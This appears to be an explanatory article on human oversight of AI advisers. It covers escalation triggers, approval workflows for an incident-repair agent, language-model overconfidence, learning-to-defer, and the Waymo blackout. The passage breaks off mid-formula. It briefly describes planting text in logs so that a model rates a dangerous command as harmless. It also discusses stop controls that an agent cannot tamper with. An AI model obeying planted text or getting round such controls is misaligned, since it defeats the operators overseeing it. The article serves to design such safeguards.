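# Human oversight of AI advisers: escalation, manual triggers and override rights

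## What it means to keep an AI as an adviser

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend what to do, and a person then decides. An online shop, for example, might use a program that reads each complaint, examines the customer's photograph of the damaged goods and recommends paying or refusing a refund. An employee can accept the recommendation, reject it or change the amount. The program is an AI adviser, a system that gives an assessment or proposes an action but leaves the decision to a person. The employee is the operator, the person who receives the assessment. Rejecting or changing the program's proposal is called an override.

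Suppose the shop gets busy and its managers let the program pay refunds below £50 without asking anyone. This is bounded autonomy, permission to act alone only within stated limits. In *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter on military systems, Schraagen models the phrase on "bounded rationality", the economist Herbert Simon's term for how people reason using simplified pictures of the world. Schraagen argues that machines likewise act independently only within tasks, conditions and constraints that people set beforehand. People therefore exercise much of their control before anyone switches the machine on. In the shop, whoever set the £50 limit has more control over small refunds than the employee at the desk.

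A request for £400 still goes to the employee, because it meets a condition that the managers set in advance. Passing a case to a person in this way is called escalation. The alert is often sent as a webhook, an automatic message from one program to a set web address. The employee may also notice something that no condition covers, such as forty refunds in an hour for the same kettle, and press a button that pauses all payments. That button is a manual trigger, a control that lets a person start a review, pause the system or stop it without waiting for an escalation. Escalation fails if the program does not detect that a case is doubtful, and a manual trigger works only if someone is watching closely enough to use it.

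An override right is the recognised authority to override an AI system. It may come from the software, an organisation's rules or the law, as it does for high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act. A person can hold this right without being able to use it well. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz write that an effective overseer needs enough control over the system and its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, and intentions that fit the role. An employee who has a reject button but cannot see the customer's photograph has the control but lacks the knowledge. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), warns that poor designs can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

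### Levels of automation

Engineers rank such arrangements by how much they leave to the machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It applies a ten-level scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, prints the whole scale, condensed here:

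| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one | Choosing and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a limited time | A veto against the clock |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or only when the computer so decides | Finding out and repairing |
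| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

An AI adviser falls within levels 2 to 5. Level 6 is a borderline case because an operator who has stepped away from the desk has in effect agreed. Bounded autonomy has no single level. The shop's program, for example, runs at level 7 for a £20 refund and at level 5 for a £400 one. A system can also have a low level of automation for choosing and a high level for analysing. If the program sorts the complaints and hides those it rates as unfounded, it determines much of the outcome before the employee makes a choice.

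Cummings reports that such scales are often criticized for describing who holds authority but little of how people and machines work together. For example, two offices may both run at level 5 even if staff in one read every case and staff in the other click "approve" without reading the case.

It also matters when the person steps in. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguishes approving an output ("human in the loop"), monitoring with the power to intervene ("human on the loop"), and examining a result after someone contests it. Approval can stop a mistake before it does harm, but the work grows with every case. Monitoring takes less work per case but requires attention through long stretches in which nothing happens. Review afterwards leaves time to think, but it comes too late for anything irreversible, such as a dose of medicine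 a hospital has already given. Gaube and colleagues point out that looking at many cases together can expose faults that no single case reveals, such as a slow decline in accuracy or unfair treatment of one group.

### Automation bias, complacency and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. Psychologists call following wrong advice a commission error and missing an unflagged problem an omission error. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate.

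The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Only one student followed none. The students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in the aid is a poor explanation for these errors. Knowing that the aid made mistakes evidently did not lead them to check its instructions.

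Skitka considers two explanations for commission errors. People may stop looking for other evidence once they have an instruction, or they may see the evidence and discount it. Showing the evidence beside the advice on screen should help people who never looked for it, but may do little for people who saw it and still trusted the machine.

A related problem is complacency, in which people check a system less because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, finds that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Skitka's students, for example, also had a joystick to manage. An experiment that gives people one screen and nothing else to do may therefore make oversight look better than it would be on a busy ward.

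Too many requests, on the other hand, can cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings or approval requests after seeing many that needed no action. If the shop's worried managers cut the limit from £50 to £10, the employee receives far more requests, most of them unremarkable, and has less time for each. A cautious escalation rule can therefore weaken the human check it was meant to strengthen.

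### Bainbridge's argument about practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, describes how designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators. The operators usually had to watch the machine and take over when it failed, a difficulty that better screens and fewer alarms would not remove.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like the novice. Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant and their sense of what it is doing at the moment. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the plant was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no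 time for this. People have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than they would in normal running.

Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Managers also install a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then ask the operator to verify its decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and may lack the judgement needed to do that. On this argument, the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators seldom have to step in. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical,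 and wanted failures of automatic systems to be obvious.

The argument applies more strongly to bounded autonomy than to plain advice. An employee who used to decide every refund but now sees only the disputed £400 claims gets less practice and can lose their sense of what an ordinary complaint looks like. Plain advice has a milder version of the problem. Bainbridge observed that people who follow a computer's instructions get no practice in working things out for themselves.

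### Counting good and bad overrides

Overrides can repair the AI's mistakes or spoil its correct answers, and a simple formula adds up the two. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. People wrongly override a share f of its correct answers and correct a share c of its wrong ones. The share of cases that end correctly, the joint accuracy, is then

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

The left-hand term counts the AI's correct answers that people keep, and the right-hand term counts its wrong answers that people fix. People improve on the AI only if they fix more answers than they spoil, so c must exceed f × p/(1 − p).

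If an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases (p = 0.95) and people wrongly override 3% of its correct answers (f = 0.03), they spoil 28.5 correct answers. To improve accuracy, they must fix more than 28.5 of the AI's 50 errors, so c must exceed 57%. The threshold is this high because there are nineteen times as many correct answers to spoil as errors to fix. If the AI were right 99% of the time and f stayed the same, people would spoil about 30 answers and have only 10 errors to fix, so they would lower accuracy even if they caught every error.

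Escalation can change these odds. If the AI hands over only low-confidence cases, and is right in 70% of them, then at the same f people need to correct just over 7% of its errors to be useful. This depends on the AI being less confident in the cases it gets wrong. It helps if its confidence is calibrated, so that answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If repairing a wrong answer prevents ten times as much harm as spoiling a correct one causes, the threshold in the example of 1,000 cases drops from 57% to 5.7%. A hospital could reasonably accept many needless overrides to catch one dangerous error. The formula also omits the staff time spent on review.

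Getting people to follow the AI more often lowers f, but it also lowers c unless they can tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments, one made from the photographs and one from the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, although agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct. When the two disagreed, seeing the conflict did not change their decisions.

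### Two standards of success

Oversight can be judged by whether people and AI together do better than the AI alone, or by the more modest standard that people do no worse with the AI than without it. The first standard matters more to an organisation that could realistically let the AI run unattended, because it needs to know whether its reviewers improve the results. If the organisation would otherwise rely on its staff, the second matters more, because the main concern is whether the AI harms their work.

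Skitka's flight simulation lets us compare students who had an aid with both students who had none and the aid alone. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average, and students without it to 83.68. The aid clearly helped the students overall, even though it made them miss events that they would otherwise have caught. Students with the aid did only slightly better than the aid alone, and the difference is too small to support a strong conclusion.

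An AI adviser can fail to meet even the modest standard. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. The danger is clearest when the AI is less accurate than its user, as with the failing heart-sound AI that researchers gave to doctors. It proves little that doctors can outperform such an AI, and it is more useful to ask whether they would have done better without it.

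Gaube and colleagues reserve the word "synergy" for the most demanding result, in which people and AI together outperform either alone. This is uncommon, and Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In many of those cases, a strong AI may still have helped people improve, even though they did not perform as well as the AI alone.

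Organisations often track the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that people reject or change. It is much easier to measure than either standard, but by itself it cannot show whether either has been met. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and that people follow 66.7% of the time. Joint accuracy is 100% if every override falls on a wrong answer, and 33.3% if every override falls on a correct one. Even with an AI that is right 95% of the time, an override rate of 5% could mean joint accuracy anywhere from 90% to 100%.

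A very low rate is just as ambiguous, since it may reflect excellent advice or an employee who has stopped reading it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people who accept everything from an accurate system may score well even though they are only complying with it. There is also no correct rate to aim for. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on a normal level of acceptance and usually judge reliance by whether the advice was correct.

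When an operator accepts wrong advice, knowing the correct answer doesn't show whether the AI misled the operator or both made the same mistake independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance on the AI when a person's initial decision already matched its advice. Researchers therefore often record a person's judgement before showing the AI's answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) used initial answers in this way to study question-answering teams. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct AI advice, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where their initial answer was right.

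## An assistant for computer failures that must ask before it acts

Suppose the online shop's checkout starts rejecting orders. Several computers, called workers, process the orders, and one is using old prices from its cache, a temporary store that saves it from looking up each price every time. Emptying the cache would probably fix this. An AI adviser can find the fault quickly by searching the shop's logs, which record what its programs do, but a mistaken fix could disrupt a worker that was running well.

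A tutorial from a company that sells log-search software, Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, takes an incident of this kind through a workflow, a program that runs a fixed series of steps:

1. An engineer starts the workflow, which searches the last 30 minutes of logs for the message "checkout failed: stale pricing cache".
2. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as log search, investigates further. It returns a likely cause, the supporting evidence and its confidence, and states whether the evidence supports emptying the cache on one worker, checkout-worker-07.
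3. The workflow opens a case file and saves the analysis in it.
4. The next step would change a running system, so the workflow stops and displays a form. The engineer must answer yes or no and may add notes.
5. After a yes, the workflow empties the cache, searches the logs for the same error and files the result. After a no, it files the refusal and changes nothing.

Elastic only simulates the emptying of the cache, so that readers can safely try both answers.

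The AI has little freedom in this example. A person wrote the fix and its target into the workflow beforehand, and the AI reports only whether they suit the evidence. The searches could still mislead the engineer. The first looks only for stale-cache errors, so it cannot show whether there are other faults. The search after the fix covers the previous five minutes, so it would also count errors from before the fix.

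Elastic's sample waits for an engineer to open the form. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes a workflow that also alerts the reviewer. It saves the evidence, the AI's reasoning and the proposed action in lasting storage, so that the reviewer can still see them hours later. It then sends a webhook to an approval application. The message carries a task token, a random string that identifies the paused step. The reviewer answers in the application, which sends the token back with a report of success or failure. According to AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions*, the workflow continues only when the token returns. It can wait for up to a year unless its designers set a shorter limit.

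The engineer's answer needs a fixed format so that the workflow can choose a branch without interpreting a sentence such as "fine, if traffic is low". A yes-or-no field meets this need, but it doesn't let the engineer approve the same fix for a different worker. AWS also lets the surrounding application receive the proposed action and change its details before running it.

### What the reviewer needs to know

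An engineer alerted at night may have little information beyond the request itself. The table lists what a request should contain and what the tutorial's sample provides.

| The request should give | Elastic's sample |
|---|---|
| The exact action | Empty the pricing cache on checkout-worker-07 only |
| The evidence | The number of matching errors, with a case number for the full analysis |
| The AI's confidence | Only in the case file |
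| Alternatives | None |
| The reason for escalating | Not stated |
| The deadline | Not stated, although the whole workflow has a 30-minute limit |
| What happens if nobody answers | Not stated |

The sample also gives the fix's expected effect and how much of the system it could disturb (one worker). Finally, it omits what happens if reviewers decline or do nothing, which Elastic itself advises including.

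If the AI offers no alternatives, the engineer can compare its fix only with doing nothing, even though restarting the worker or sending its orders elsewhere might be safer. The reason for escalating shows the engineer what to check. If the AI is unsure of the cause, the engineer should examine the diagnosis, but if the fix would delete data, the engineer should first confirm the target. Stating the AI's confidence is useful only if the number is reliable, and even then it may not improve people's decisions.

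### One action, for a limited time

An engineer who approves a request as vague as "fix the checkout" could authorise far more than they intended. The approval should name the action, the target and the settings, and the workflow should run exactly those. If the AI could change the target after the engineer answered, the workflow could run an action the engineer had not approved.

A request for approval also needs to expire, because the evidence behind it gets old. By the time an engineer answers a midnight request at 3 a.m., a colleague may have replaced the software on the worker, and the same errors may have a new cause. Elastic's product documentation, *Human-in-the-loop workflows*, lists a default expiry of 72 hours for forms in one version of the software and no expiry in another. A company that keeps either default could run a fix based on evidence that is three days old.

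If nobody answers an approval request in time, the usual safe choice is to block the action. An example for Amazon's cloud, Serverless Land's *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow*, rejects the request automatically after 24 hours. This suits a request to delete data. But if a checkout is broken, the business loses more orders while the request waits, so the workflow should alert a second engineer well before the deadline.

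The software must also control who can answer a request and how often. Elastic accepts only the first response, so two engineers cannot trigger the same fix twice. It can also send links that let people respond without signing in, but warns against using them for destructive or hard-to-reverse actions.

A standing approval lets similar actions run in future without a new request. AWS advises limiting each one to a specific command, setting or resource, and making sure it can be withdrawn. For example, an approval could let the assistant empty only one worker's pricing cache, which keeps its autonomy bounded. Permission to run any maintenance command would remove human review from a whole class of actions.

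Each decision's record should include the evidence; the AI's proposal and confidence; the reviewer's identity, answer and reasons; the times of the request and reply; and what the system did next. Small errors can make the record useless. One of Elastic's sample messages fills in the text after "Approved by" from the notes field, so if an engineer typed "looks fine", the message would read "Approved by looks fine" instead of naming the engineer.

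After an override, someone should record the true cause of the fault once it is known. Otherwise the shop cannot tell good overrides from bad ones. Refusals are especially hard to judge because the proposed fix never ran. If an engineer refused to empty the cache and restarted a database instead, and the errors then stopped, the refusal was probably right.

### What starts a review

In the tutorial, every run of the workflow stops for approval. A system that handles hundreds of incidents needs conditions that select some of them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, treat the choice of these conditions as a form of oversight in its own right. Five common conditions have different blind spots:

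| Condition | Example at the shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The AI is 60% sure that the cache is at fault | Mistakes made with high confidence |
| Irreversible action | The fix would delete order records | Small, reversible mistakes that add up |
| Missing evidence | One worker has stopped sending logs | Complete but misleading evidence |
| Conflict with a rule | The fix would change the payment system, which is off limits | Harm that no rule anticipated |
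| Random sample | An engineer checks one in 50 routine fixes | Errors in the other 49 |

Several forms of oversight can operate together. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that run on their own until they meet a warning sign such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* uses impact and reversibility to decide which actions run automatically, which run and notify a person, and which need approval. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regular audits of the human oversight.

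The AI should not decide alone whether its action is risky. An attacker might plant text in the logs that leads a language model to rate a dangerous command as harmless. AWS therefore recommends making this decision with fixed rules, which can check an AI rating as an extra input.

If low confidence is the only condition, a system that is confidently wrong never escalates. This is a common failure. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three language models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Another copy of the same model then inspected each finished change and estimated the chance that it worked:

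| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The copies gave 72% of the failed changes at least a 70% chance of success. A rule that called an engineer only when confidence fell below 70% would have let all of those changes through. Watching for a drop in confidence during the work would not have solved the problem, because GPT's and Claude's confidence usually fell as they worked, by about as much on tasks they solved as on tasks they failed.

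A shop also needs manual triggers for problems the AI doesn't detect. Customers may complain about wrong prices while the logs look normal, because the worker completes each order without an error. An engineer can then start an investigation by hand, as in Elastic's sample, or pause all automatic fixes. Customer-service staff may need a trigger too, since they are likely to hear of the problem first.

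A stop control should not depend on the AI to carry it out. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of AI agents, recommend controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. If an engineer types "stop", the language model has to interpret the message and comply, whereas withdrawing its access to the workers halts its changes whether or not it complies. The report describes responses ranging from slowing the agent down, to pausing and isolating it, to shutting it down completely. It also recommends ways to reverse what the agent has already done, because stopping a faulty repair does not undo the damage.

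### When a review is worth its cost

One way to choose which cases to escalate is to compare the harm from an error with the burden of a review. Let e be the probability that the AI's proposal is wrong, L the harm from the error and r the burden of a review. As before, c is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches.

If the system acts alone, the expected loss is eL. If a person reviews the proposal, the shop pays r for the review and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, for an expected total of r + e(1 − c)L. Review is cheaper when

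r + e(1 − c)L < eL, which simplifies to e × c × L > r.

The system should escalate when the probability of error, multiplied by the cost of the error and the chance that a reviewer will catch it, exceeds the cost of review. If a review costs $20, an error costs $2,000 and reviewers catch 60% of errors, it should escalate when the probability of error exceeds 20 ÷ (0.6 × 2,000), or about 1.7%.

The formula also shows why irreversible actions should have their own rule. If an error would cost $200,000, the threshold falls to 0.017%, and the assistant could not realistically be confident enough to justify acting alone.

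Worse reviewers raise the threshold. If they catch only 20% of errors, perhaps because they are overloaded, review is worth its cost only above 5%. Waiting also raises the threshold. If the checkout loses $50 a minute and an engineer takes ten minutes to answer, each review costs $520 instead of $20, and the threshold rises to about 43%. A shop like this might let the AI empty a cache immediately and have an engineer check the result afterwards.

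The simple rule assumes that reviewers never refuse a correct fix. If they wrongly refuse 3% of correct fixes and each wrong refusal costs $500, the threshold rises from 1.7% to about 2.9%, assuming a $20 review and no cost for waiting. A shop can estimate these rates by having engineers review past cases with known causes, including some in which the AI was wrong.

### Language models' confidence

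The cost rule requires a probability of error, and the easiest source is the AI's own confidence. An error in that number can lead to the wrong decision about whether to escalate. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success before starting work at 99% on average, but it solved 22% of the tasks. At the shop's costs, a 1% chance of error would make a review worth $12, less than its $20 cost, so the system would act alone. With the true failure rate of 78%, the review would be worth $936.

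Too little confidence also costs money. If the AI reports a 5% chance of error when the true chance is 0.5%, a review worth $6 appears to be worth $60. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. A shop using such a model would get needless requests about routine faults and too few about difficult ones.

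Calibration also varies widely between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score depends on correct answers as well as accurate confidence, so it is not a pure test of calibration. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105, but five models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, and did worse than older Google models. A shop that changes its model should therefore test its escalation threshold again.

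*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of? (2025)* tested models on 1,140 short programming tasks, and every model overestimated its success. More capable Claude models tended to overestimate by less, but this trend did not appear among GPT or Llama models.

A much stronger model was still badly overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved mathematical problems it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, it put its chance of success at 61.7% on average but solved nine (10.3%). Letting the model choose problems it expected to solve probably exaggerated the gap, because it would tend to pick those whose difficulty it underestimated.

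Its ratings were still useful for ranking. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. An organisation could use the AI's confidence to rank cases, and use its own records to work out how often the AI is wrong at each confidence level. If fixes with a stated confidence of 95% have worked only 80% of the time, the cost rule should use an error probability of 20%.

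Such a correction helps only if higher confidence goes with better answers. Kaddour and colleagues almost eliminated GPT-5.2 Codex's average calibration error by fitting its estimates to actual results. But when they paired a successful change with a failed one, the model had given the successful change the higher estimate only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The corrected estimates would be right on average but do little to help an engineer choose which changes to inspect. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write? (2026)*, a study of how language models guess a writer's age, reports a more extreme case. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was correct or tended to be higher for wrong answers.

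Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs produced better estimates. In one case, a reviewer gave a faulty change an 85% chance of success, while a reviewer told to look for bugs noticed a missing step and gave it 25%. The share of failed changes given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%, while the cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, though, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad changes about equally. Consulting several models does not guarantee accurate estimates either. Before work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

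If the cases are independent, the shop would need about 180 in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below the 1.7% threshold. Twenty successful repairs would be far too few to justify removing the approval step.

### From declining to answer to choosing who decides

The cost rule has a long history in pattern recognition, the study of programs that sort inputs into categories. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits a 1970 paper by Chow with the basic model, which lets a program decline to answer at a fixed cost. The program should answer only when the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of declining. If an error costs $2,000 and declining costs $20, it should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. The shop's rule is the same when the reviewer catches every error.

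*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability (2000)* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities it uses contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. For example, if the AI is more overconfident about database faults than about cache faults, the shop could require higher confidence before letting it repair a database.

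A fixed penalty for declining also takes no account of who receives the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which a program learns when to hand over a case based on both its own weaknesses and those of the person who would decide. In their example, a program is poor at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma. A confidence rule would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. *Predict Responsibly* proves that the older approach, with its fixed penalty, is a special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input. The experiments used simulated decision-makers, so they did not test the method's effect on real staff.

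Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the best rule for the case in which all errors cost the same and asking is free. The program should defer when

the probability that its best answer is right ≤ the probability that the expert is right on this case.

If the AI is 70% likely to identify a network fault correctly and the engineer on duty is 60% likely to, the AI should decide. If the AI is 95% likely to be right about a payment fault and the engineer 99%, the engineer should decide. A rule based only on the AI's confidence, with a cutoff of 90% for example, would leave the network fault to the engineer and the payment fault to the AI.

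One way to apply this is to train the AI first, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the AI is too simple to learn every kind of case. In their example, the expert is perfect on a large group of cases that the AI cannot learn. An AI trained to fit both this group and a smaller one does badly on both. If it learns to predict and to defer at the same time, it can leave the large group to the expert and specialise in the smaller one.

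Their method adds "defer" to the program's list of possible answers. For each training example, it minimises

−log(probability given to the correct answer) − m × log(probability given to "defer"),

where m is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if the expert was wrong. The first part rewards the program for the correct answer. The second rewards deferring, but only on examples that the expert got right, so the program learns where the expert is reliable.

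This requires a record of the expert's decisions on cases with known answers, which few organisations will have for rare faults. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans (2022)* tries to use fewer cases by choosing ones that reveal where the expert makes mistakes. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing (2025)* reviews later work that extends the approach to several experts. An organisation could use this to send database faults to one engineer and network faults to another.

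In these models the expert decides alone once the program defers, but an engineer in an approval workflow sees the AI's proposal first and may be swayed by it. A record of engineers working unaided could therefore overstate how many of the AI's errors they will catch. Engineers' accuracy can also change after the program is trained. A program trained on rested engineers' decisions may keep sending cases to people who now have a long queue or approve proposals out of habit.

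## Robotaxis waiting for human answers in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, stopped at junctions to wait for human advice. Here a person advises and the machine decides, the reverse of the refund desk and checkout repair cases. The case is useful because it tested an escalation channel in public.

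### Advice that the car can refuse

Waymo's software does all the driving. When it meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines, who might suggest a path around an obstacle. In a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that agents never steer or drive the car and that the software can reject their suggestions. Agents do not watch the cars. Each answers one request, then returns to a pool to wait for the next, so an agent is unlikely to notice a problem the software has missed.

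The software sometimes sends a request as an extra check even when it could confidently proceed, and it usually resolves the request itself before anyone answers. Waymo said the average time from request to answer was "a matter of seconds". Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio can work only if few cars need an answer at the same time.

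### The evening of 20 December

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases, though, a car asks an agent to confirm that it can cross, and it waits until someone answers. Waymo (2026) gave the following timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service:

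| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and hurries to park or recall its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

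Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, a figure that some later accounts mistook for the number of stalled cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the number caused by unanswered questions.

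Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, at least four for every long stop. The cars could evidently handle most dark junctions, and the weak point was the queue for confirmations.

At least three stopped Waymo cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. In January, at the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer had described such stops as few and short.

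City staff could see the problem but struggled to report it to Waymo. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that staff had called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one person had spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo blamed the surge in assistance requests for the slow hotline too. The hotline was the closest thing the city had to a manual trigger, and it backed up at the same time as the channel between the cars and their agents. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to clear the cars off the road.

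### A software failure or a management failure

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that some experts first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo later attributed the delays to the number of requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and argued that the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

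Waymo told the city that it had not suspended service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and because the power company's repair estimates had been too optimistic. The first reason justifies finishing trips already under way, but doesn't explain why the service stayed open for almost an hour after the surge began. The blackout was also foreseeable. The engineer Missy Cummings told Axios that "California loses power all the time."

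Waymo's account largely supports Koopman, since the company added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals only after the blackout. But software design also contributed, because Waymo had set its cars to ask for confirmation readily in the early days of the service and kept that rule as the fleet grew.

Outsiders still cannot calculate how short of staff Waymo was. At the January conference, Waymo claimed that the number of stopped vehicles was a trade secret, but three weeks later it published the number of stops. At the city's hearing in March, it declined to give the ratio of agents to cars or to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

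### A wrong answer about a school bus

Even a prompt answer can be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car stopped and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt. These findings are preliminary and come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

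The escalation worked, in that the car stopped correctly and asked about the right thing, but the human's wrong answer then overrode its decision to stop. Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Those assurances are more plausible when the car can check the advice itself. If an agent suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist, but a car that asks whether a bus's signals are active probably has little with which to check the answer.

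Waymo has not published an error rate for its agents, and one case is not enough to estimate it. A long queue could plausibly make errors more common by pressuring agents to answer faster. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time.

### How a queue grows

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 agents can each answer one request a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, the agents are free half the time. If a blackout raises that to 90, the backlog grows by 30 requests a minute and reaches 600 after 20 minutes. A car that asks for help then waits ten minutes, because the agents need that long to answer the 600 requests ahead of it.

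In general, if a requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer s, where a is larger than s, then after t minutes

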